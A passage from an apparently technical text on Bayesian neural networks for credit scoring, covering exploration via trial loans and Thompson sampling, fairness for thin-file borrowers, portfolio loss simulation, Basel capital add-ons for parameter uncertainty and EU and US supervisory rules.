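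A human reviewer may not do better than the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that the reviewer has no better access to the applicant's future than the model does, and that people who see a model's prediction often follow it even when it is wrong. A lender can measure the benefit of review by sending a random half of the applicants near its referral threshold to underwriters and comparing the profit from the two halves, after subtracting the cost of the reviews. The lender would need many loans to detect a difference of about €20, because a single default costs €6,000.

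### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses lending to illustrate this "selective labels" problem. According to *Profitable Bandits* (2018), new scoring rules come from the records of clients an earlier rule selected, so the new rules are unreliable for people the earlier rule excluded.

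A lender that wrongly approves a group of applicants soon learns of its error from their defaults, but if it wrongly declines them, it gets no repayment data to correct the error, and the group's PD distribution stays as wide as before. Treating every declined applicant as a defaulter would narrow the distribution around the wrong value. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that this assumption would especially harm marginalized groups.

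Other lenders' records can supply some of the missing repayment data on rejected applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tracked how rejected US mortgage applicants repaid their credit cards, car loans and home-equity lines. They counted an applicant as a defaulter if any of these was at least 90 days overdue within two years of the application. Among approved applicants, this measure was closely related to default on the mortgage itself. More than 90% of all applicants had at least one other loan, but the method cannot be used for someone with no other credit, such as a recent immigrant.

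### Trial loans

The remaining option is to lend to some of these applicants and observe whether they repay. Suppose that a group of thin-file applicants all have the same PD, which is equally likely to be 1% or 5.2%. The mean is 3.1%, so each loan has an expected loss of €41, and a lender that considers each application separately will always decline them.

Instead, the lender could make 100 trial loans, at an expected cost of €4,065. If at most two borrowers default, the lower PD is then likely enough for the lender to approve later applicants. This happens 92% of the time if the PD is 1%, and 10% of the time if it is 5.2%. The trial's results are worth an expected €32 per later applicant, so it pays for itself if at least 127 more such people apply. With trial loans of €1,000 instead of €10,000, it would cost a tenth as much and need only 13 later applicants, provided that people repay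 small loans as reliably as large ones and that running costs shrink in proportion.

*A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (2022) simulates a more drastic version, in which the lender approves every applicant in the first period and trains its model on the results. The simulation assumes the lender then learns each borrower's true repayment probability, but a real lender sees only who defaulted, so it would learn far more slowly.

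MacKay's 1992 paper on classification networks anticipated the idea of selecting data for what they teach. It derived a rule that picks the next case by how much information its outcome is expected to provide. Under the normal approximation, one loan reduces the variance $s^2$ of the borrower's log-odds to

$$\frac{s^2}{1+p(1-p)\,s^2}$$

One loan to the thin-file applicant reduces the variance by about 2%, and one to the high-risk applicant reduces it by about 11%. A lender that cared only about information would therefore choose the high-risk applicant, at an expected loss of about €1,000, so the lender needs a rule that also counts the cost.

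### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a simple way to combine earning with learning. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe it as a method for sequences of decisions that must balance immediate performance against information for the future. A lender with a BNN would repeat four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior.
2. Compute every current applicant's PD with those weights.
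3. Approve the applicants whose PD is below the cut-off.
4. Update the posterior when the repayments and defaults come in.

The thin-file applicant passes in 58% of draws and the high-risk applicant in 2.5%, as in the table. As loans accumulate, the draws vary less and the experiments gradually stop. If the thin-file group turns out to have low PDs, nearly every draw will eventually lead to approval.

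Early on, approving the thin-file applicant 58% of the time costs an average of €24 per application. The method also declines the well-documented applicant in 25% of draws, which gives up about €5 per application. The lender learns nothing from these declines, because a declined application provides no repayment data. A lender would do better to approve everyone who passes on the mean PD and use the draws only to approve additional applicants.

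*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (Kiatsupaibul, Chansiripas and colleagues, 2022) compared Thompson sampling with a "greedy" lender that always uses the plug-in PD. In the main simulations, applicants belonged to four groups with unrelated default patterns, and all the lenders used logistic regression. In the more realistic version, each round brought 100 new applicants, and the lender had to fund ten of them.

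When defaults actually followed a logistic regression, Thompson sampling eventually made better decisions than the greedy lender, which had settled too early on one of the less profitable groups. Information-directed sampling, which ranks applicants by expected regret, raised to a power, divided by the information that the loan would provide, did even better. With only one group and new applicants in each round, the greedy lender did best, because the applicants varied enough for it to learn what it needed from them.

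Thompson sampling failed when the lenders' model was wrong. When Kiatsupaibul and colleagues generated defaults from a neural network but the lenders kept using logistic regression, the greedy lender did better than Thompson sampling whether or not the applicants changed, and no lender made a profit. A BNN could fit such data better, but none was tested. The simulations also used an average default rate of about 27%. At that rate, one loan provides about ten times as much information about the log-odds as a loan with a PD of 2%, so an ordinary consumer lender would learn much more slowly.

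Random approval raises legal problems too. Lee and colleagues note that two people with identical data may get different answers, and that the lender may decline someone its own model predicts will repay. Either could breach anti-discrimination law, and customers may think the process unfair even if it is legal. In an earlier study that they cite, randomized policies overtook a fixed rule only at the 50th step, which would be far too late if the lender had to wait a year for repayments at each step. A lender can avoid random selection by offering a small first loan to everyone in a defined group.

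### Effects on thin-file borrowers

How a lender responds to uncertainty affects whether thin-file borrowers can get credit. If it declines everyone with a wide PD distribution, they cannot build the credit record that would narrow it. If it instead pays €20 for the check, which is worth €36, about 54% of applicants like the thin-file one will get the loan, and the lender will gain €16 per application on average. Lee and colleagues favour a similar approach, in which the lender explores more where it is more uncertain. In their simulations, this improved measures of fairness without reducing the lender's expected profit.

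Blattner and Nelson measured how much thin files matter in the US mortgage market, using the credit records of 50 million people. A widely used credit score had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter with the lowest incomes. Fitting a separate model for each group or giving the smaller groups more weight in training barely narrowed the gap. Differences in the files explained about half of it, as minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, a short history or a past default. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. In an account of the research published by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Blattner adds that a single default several years ago may reveal little about the future. A BNN trained on the same files could show how uncertain these applicants' PDs are, but it could not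 supply the missing history.

Blattner and Nelson also used a model of mortgage lending to estimate the effect of better information. Making the score as precise for minority applicants as for others raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. For low-income applicants, equal precision raised the approval rate by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders also stopped approving some people whose risk was too high. The running examples show the same two effects. If the lender knew every PD, it would approve 58% of applicants like the thin-file one, all of whom it now declines, but decline 25% of those like the well-documented one.

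These estimates come from a model, not an experiment. The model assumes competitive lenders and changes only the precision of the score. In the same model, removing all the other information that lenders use, such as debt-to-income ratios, widened the gap in wrongful rejections between disadvantaged applicants and others. This indirectly supports looking beyond the score when a file is thin.

Even a helpful review can disadvantage thin-file applicants, because they wait longer for an answer and depend more on an individual loan officer's judgment. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It compares two designs, one that withholds uncertain predictions from the loan officer and one that shows them with a warning flag. The article considers the flag legally safer, because every applicant still gets the benefit of the model,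 but it leaves open whether flags improve decisions.

Its analysis measures uncertainty by the entropy of a single stated probability, which is highest when that probability is 50%. In a lending portfolio, a threshold on this entropy would flag the high-risk applicant long before the thin-file one. A lender that refers applicants by the value of further information would flag the thin-file applicant first, and would use its reviews on people it might then approve.

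## Loan portfolios and capital

Random variation in defaults averages out over many loans, but an error shared by many borrowers' PDs does not. The lender therefore needs enough capital to survive if its network has underestimated the risk of a whole group of borrowers.

### How defaults add up

Suppose $N$ borrowers all have the same PD, $p$, which the lender does not know. For a given $p$, and if they default independently, the number of defaults $D$ has a mean of $Np$ and a variance of $Np(1-p)$. The total variance is the average of that variance over the PD distribution plus the variance of the mean:

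$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=N\,\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+N^2\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The first term comes from chance and grows in proportion to the number of loans. The second comes from parameter uncertainty and grows with the square of that number. With the PD distributions of the two applicants from the earlier sections, 1,000 loans of each type give:

| | Well-documented | Thin-file |
| --- | --- | --- |
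| Expected defaults | 21 | 31 |
| Standard deviation if the PD were known to equal its mean | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Standard deviation with one unknown PD | 7.7 | 35 |

Parameter uncertainty contributes more than chance to the uncertainty in a portfolio's default rate once the portfolio holds more than about 24 thin-file loans or 520 well-documented ones. Beyond that point, adding more loans of the same type does little to reduce the uncertainty.

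One PD for everybody is the extreme case. If $c$ is the correlation between any two borrowers' uncertain PDs, and $\bar p$ is the mean PD, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=N\bar p(1-\bar p)+N(N-1)\,c\operatorname{Var}(p)$$

With $c=0.1$, the standard deviation for the thin-file loans is 12 defaults instead of 35. With $c=0$ it is 5.5, the same as if the lender knew that every PD equalled the mean, so the width of the individual PD distributions has no effect on the portfolio. A lender therefore has to know how strongly the errors in its PD estimates are correlated across borrowers.

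### Simulating the whole book

A BNN supplies this information if the lender applies each draw of the weights to every borrower. One round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights from the posterior.
2. Compute the PD of every borrower in the book with those weights.
3. Let each borrower default or repay at random according to that PD.
4. Add up the losses.

After many thousands of rounds, the totals approximate the distribution of the portfolio's loss. Luo and Shevchenko (2010), in *Markov chain Monte Carlo estimation of default and recovery*, used the same order for a model of corporate defaults with five parameters, drawing the parameters first and then simulating the entire portfolio. For a small credit network of about 100 weights, applying a thousand draws to a million borrowers takes a billion passes through the network, which a modern processor completes in minutes.

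If the lender kept only a separate interval for each borrower, it could not recover the range of portfolio losses implied by the five networks drawn earlier. Those networks gave the thin-file applicant PDs from 0.5% to 6.9% and the well-documented applicant PDs from 1.4% to 2.9%. For a book with 1,000 borrowers of each type, they predict 22, 35, 40, 46 and 98 defaults. At a loss of €6,000 per default, total losses range from €132,000 to €588,000. If the lender instead drew each borrower's PD independently from that borrower's own distribution, the high and low PDs would cancel out, and every round of draws would predict about 48 defaults, with none near 98.

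Errors can also offset each other. In the example with weights for income and credit limit, the PD was uncertain for applicants with a high income and a low limit. It is just as uncertain for applicants with a low income and a high limit, but a network that underestimates the first group's log-odds overestimates the second's. If every applicant has a plug-in PD of 2%, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is about 19 for 500 loans to each group, compared with 35 for 1,000 loans to one group. A lender can't see this difference from the individual intervals because they are equally wide in both groups.

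### Losses in a very bad year

Bank capital is meant to cover losses in a very bad year as well as typical fluctuations. The Basel formula looks at the loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in 1,000, called the 99.9% value at risk. It assumes that a single economic factor affects all borrowers and that the portfolio is so large that individual luck averages out. If the PD is $p$ and the strength of the common factor is $\rho$, the default rate in such a year is

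$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)+3.09\sqrt{\rho}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution and 3.09 is its 99.9% point. The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the threshold below which a borrower's finances must fall for the borrower to default. With a PD of 1% and a $\rho$ of 20%, the default rate is 14.55%.

An unknown PD fits easily into the formula. If the threshold is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the default rate in the bad year becomes

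$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+3.09\sqrt{\rho+\sigma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Parameter uncertainty thus works like a stronger common factor. A bank may suffer large losses because the economy is bad or because its PD estimates were too low, and both affect all its loans together.

To combine these two sources of risk correctly, the lender has to pool the simulated years from all five networks before finding the 99.9% default rate. Suppose $\rho$ is 10% and each network is equally likely to be right about a large thin-file portfolio. Pooling then gives a rate of 24%. Calculating the rate for each network and averaging the results gives 14.9%, which understates the risk because the worst years come mostly from the network with a PD of 6.9%. This average is also below the 16.2% that the formula gives for the average of the five PDs, because the formula is concave in the PD.

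With the full PD distribution instead of five draws, the figure rises to about 40%, compared with 17% if the PD were known to be 3.1%. Combining the 99.9% point of the PD distribution with the 99.9% point of the economy would give 69%, which is too high because it assumes two one-in-a-thousand events happen together.

These figures depend on the upper tail of the posterior, where approximations are least reliable. If one of 50 borrowers has defaulted, the normal approximation puts the 99.9th percentile of the posterior for the PD at 31%. The exact calculation gives 13% with the same prior, which is flat in the log-odds, and 17% with a uniform prior on the PD. A method that is accurate enough for the mean PD may therefore be unsuitable for setting capital.

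### How much capital the uncertainty adds

*Measuring portfolio credit risk correctly* (Tarashev, 2009) calculates the effect for a bank that has to estimate both the PD and the strength of the common factor, $\rho$. The bank holds a very large number of equal loans to identical borrowers and loses the full amount of any loan that defaults. From 10 years of data on 200 borrowers, it estimates a PD of 1% and a $\rho$ of 20%. Treating these estimates as exact gives a 99.9th percentile loss of 14.55 cents per dollar lent. Allowing for their uncertainty raises the loss by 27%, to 18.48 cents. Uncertainty about the PD alone adds 3.17 cents, while uncertainty about $\rho$ alone adds only 0.41 cents, because the bank estimates $\rho$ from monthly asset returns but the PD from yearly default rates.

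The number of years of data affects the add-on more than the number of borrowers. With 50 borrowers instead of 200, the total add-on rises from 3.93 to 5.85 cents, but with five years instead of ten it rises to 8.20 cents. Having 1,000 borrowers reduces the part due to the PD only from 3.17 to 2.49 cents. All borrowers go through the same economy, so adding more of them averages out their individual luck but not the effect of a good or bad decade.

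A posterior that ignores the dependence between observations will be too narrow. In Tarashev's main case, the PD estimate has a standard error of at least 0.47 percentage points. The standard error would be 0.22 points if the 2,000 yearly observations were independent. In the formula above, with the mean PD held at 1%, a standard deviation of 0.47 points adds 1.8 cents to the 99.9% loss, while a standard deviation of 0.22 points adds 0.4 cents. Most of the gap between 1.8 cents and Tarashev's 3.17 cents comes from the uniform prior, under which an estimate of 1% is more likely to have come from a higher true PD than from a lower one.

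The choice of prior can raise or lower the add-on. Tarashev also considered a bank with five years of data, an estimated PD of 1% and a known $\rho$, for which a uniform prior gave an add-on of 6.41 cents. A prior based on the default history of companies rated BB, whose average default rate was also about 1%, cut the add-on to 3.25 cents. With a prior based on companies rated B, which had defaulted at an average rate of 5% since 1990, the same estimate looked too optimistic, and the add-on rose to 9.15 cents.

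Meyer (2026), in *Model Risk in Credit Portfolio Models*, found a smaller effect. With a PD of 1% estimated from 1,000 observations, a $\rho$ of 10% and an LGD of 50%, PD uncertainty raised the 99.9% loss from 3.87% to 4.31% of the portfolio, or by 11%. In the formula, this is equivalent to raising $\rho$ from 10% to about 11.4%. Meyer's example of 1,000 observations is 100 borrowers over 10 years. Meyer counts these observations as independent but acknowledges that this choice is debatable. Tarashev's results suggest that 11% is too low for such data.

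### Is the business cycle counted twice?

Baviera (2020), in *The measure of model risk in credit capital requirements*, reported much larger add-ons from real data. Baviera used the yearly default rates of companies rated by Moody's from 1983 to 2019, and the losses on their bonds, to calculate how much capital a bank would need beyond what the Basel formula gives at the average PD and LGD.

| Source of uncertainty | All rated companies | Speculative-grade companies |
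| --- | --- | --- |
| PD only | 12% | 29% |
| LGD only | 6% | 9% |
| Both, independent | 19% | 40% |
| Both, correlated as in the data | 38% | 66% |

The last row is so high because defaults and losses rise together. In a recession, more companies fail, and their creditors have to sell the assets when there are few buyers. Baviera concluded that regulators should multiply the capital of banks that use point estimates by at least 1.4.

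The calculation appears to treat variation from the business cycle as estimation error. For all rated companies, the average default rate was 1.59% and the standard deviation of the yearly rates was 1.01 percentage points. Baviera's spread for the default threshold, 0.237, matches this yearly variation. But the Basel formula uses the long-run average PD, and a 37-year average is much more precise than any single year's rate. If the years were independent, the standard error of the average would be $1.01/\sqrt{37}$, or 0.17 percentage points, and the spread of the threshold would be 0.039.

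The common factor in the formula already represents the difference between good and bad years, so adding the observed variation in yearly default rates to the PD counts it twice. For a PD of 1.59%, the Basel rules set $\rho$ at about 17%, which allows these rates to vary almost twice as much, on the threshold scale, as they did in Baviera's data.

For small errors, the add-on is roughly proportional to the square of the spread. Using the standard error of the mean as the spread shrinks the add-ons of 12% and 29% to about 1% or less. Bad years tend to follow each other, so 37 years of data contain less information than 37 independent years would. Even if they contained only a third as much, the add-ons would be no more than about 3%. The link between defaults and losses is also mainly a feature of recessions, so a bank should include it in its model of the economy whether or not the model's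 parameters are uncertain.

Luo and Shevchenko provide a better estimate because they kept the two sources of variation apart. They treated the state of the economy in each year as a separate unknown and sampled it along with the PD, the strength of the common factor and three parameters for recoveries. Using similar Moody's data for 1982 to 2010, they obtained a posterior standard deviation for the PD of 0.28 points, far below the yearly variation of 1.01 points in Baviera's data. Their 99.9% losses, as a share of the portfolio, were:

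| Data | Best-fitting parameters | Average of the 99.9% losses over the posterior | All simulated years pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982–1999 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| 1982–2010 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

With the longer record, the pooled figure is about 50% above the plug-in figure, but uncertainty about the PD accounts for little of the difference. On its own, a standard deviation of 0.28 points in the PD would raise the formula's default rate for the bad year by about 4%. Most of the increase must come from the strength of the common factor and from the recoveries, which are hard to estimate from 29 years of data. The Basel rules prescribe the strength of the common factor, so a bank that uses the Basel formula does not estimate it.

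For a broad population with decades of records, uncertainty about the average PD adds a few percent to capital. It adds more when the record is short, as in Tarashev's example, and could account for most of the risk in a portfolio of thin-file borrowers if most of the uncertainty about their PDs is common to all of them.

### Adding the economy to a neural network

These models have between one and five parameters and give all borrowers the same PD, so their percentages do not apply to a BNN with 126 weights and a different PD for each borrower. The simulation order still applies, and so does the finding that a longer record is more valuable than a larger one.

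Luo and Shevchenko's separate unknown for each year also carries over. The BNNs in the earlier sections treat defaults as independent given the inputs. A lender can relax this by adding a term $u$ for the year in which each loan $n$ was observed:

$$a_n=\text{network}(\mathbf{x}_n)+u_{\text{year}(n)}$$

The yearly terms follow a normal distribution. The lender also estimates its spread, and can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the terms together with the weights. To simulate next year's losses, the lender draws a new $u$ in each round and adds it to every borrower's log-odds before step 3. The simulated losses then vary between good and bad years without the lender treating that variation as an error in the weights.

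The records must cover enough years. In Baviera's data for all rated companies, yearly default rates have a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds. If a lender's borrowers were equally sensitive to the economy, one year of records would leave the long-run level of their log-odds uncertain by about 0.6, however many borrowers it covered. That is twice the standard deviation of 0.3 assumed for the well-documented applicant. One year of training data cannot separate the borrowers' effect on the network's constant $b$ from the economy's. Even ten years may not include a severe recession, and the yearly term is then subject to the limits on forecasting economic change discussed earlier.

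### Margins for error in the capital rules

Many large banks calculate their capital requirements from their own PDs under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. Basel II required them to add a margin to these estimates related to the likely range of errors. The version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* in effect since January 2023 keeps this principle. A bank with less information must assign borrowers to grades more conservatively, and one with limited data must give its analysis a conservative bias. The rules also call for a margin if the loans in the data differ in age from the bank's current loans, since default rates in some countries peak several years after the loan is made.

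EU law is more specific. Article 179 of the Capital Requirements Regulation ties a margin of conservatism to the expected range of estimation errors. The 2017 guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA) separate the part due to general estimation error, which is based on the statistical spread of the estimate, from the parts due to poor data and to changes in lending standards or markets. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, supervisors still expect these margins and have specific expectations for machine learning, including explainability and a justification for added complexity.

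The margin of conservatism may become simpler. An EBA discussion paper (2026) considers simplified approaches to parts of the IRB rules, and Management Solutions' *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework* lists the margin among those parts. The consultation closed on 10 May 2026, and Capco's *EU Banking Supervision Simplification part 2* describes the proposals as neither final policy nor binding.

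US supervisors' guidance on models does not set a margin. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable in itself. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a BNN for credit scoring. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes and assessing model risk in aggregate, including the risk from assumptions, data or methods that several models share. This risk is similar to the problem of shared weights within one network.

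A bank could use a BNN's posterior to support the part of the EU margin that covers estimation error, but it would have to calculate that part for each rating grade. For each draw of the weights, the bank would average the PDs of all borrowers in the grade, and the spread of these averages would give the margin. Suppose a grade has a mean PD of 2.2% and consists of 90% well-documented borrowers and 10% thin-file borrowers. If each group has one unknown PD and the errors of the two groups are unrelated, the 95th percentile of the grade's average PD is about 3.4%. Averaging the borrowers' individual 95th percentiles would give 3.8%, which overstates the margin by about a third because it assumes that both groups' PDs are at their 95th percentiles at the same time.

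The bank would also have to specify whether it adds the margin to the plug-in PD or the mean PD. For thin-file borrowers, the plug-in PD is 2.0%, while the mean PD is already higher, at 3.1%. If the bank measured the margin from the plug-in PD and then added it to the mean PD, it would count part of the uncertainty twice.

Supervisors would also have good reason to ask for tests by grade because, as the EBA also points out, a single borrower's outcome can't really test a PD. Fewer than 10% of banks' PD models assign PDs on a continuous scale, and the EBA is considering requiring banks that use them to group borrowers for some tests. It also warns that finer PDs can reduce required capital without being more accurate, because the capital formula is concave. A bank that wanted to use a BNN could publish its ranges in advance and apply the earlier check against default rates to each grade. This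 would take many years, because each grade would produce only one result a year.

Until then, the bank could train the network on older loans and check its predicted ranges against defaults in the years that followed, preferably including a recession. The bank should show how much the margin changes with the prior, the number of hidden units and the sampling method. It should also show that the posterior allows for defaults that rise and fall together. A posterior for the weights does not cover errors in the records, a change in lending standards or a badly chosen network, so the bank would still need separate margins for those.
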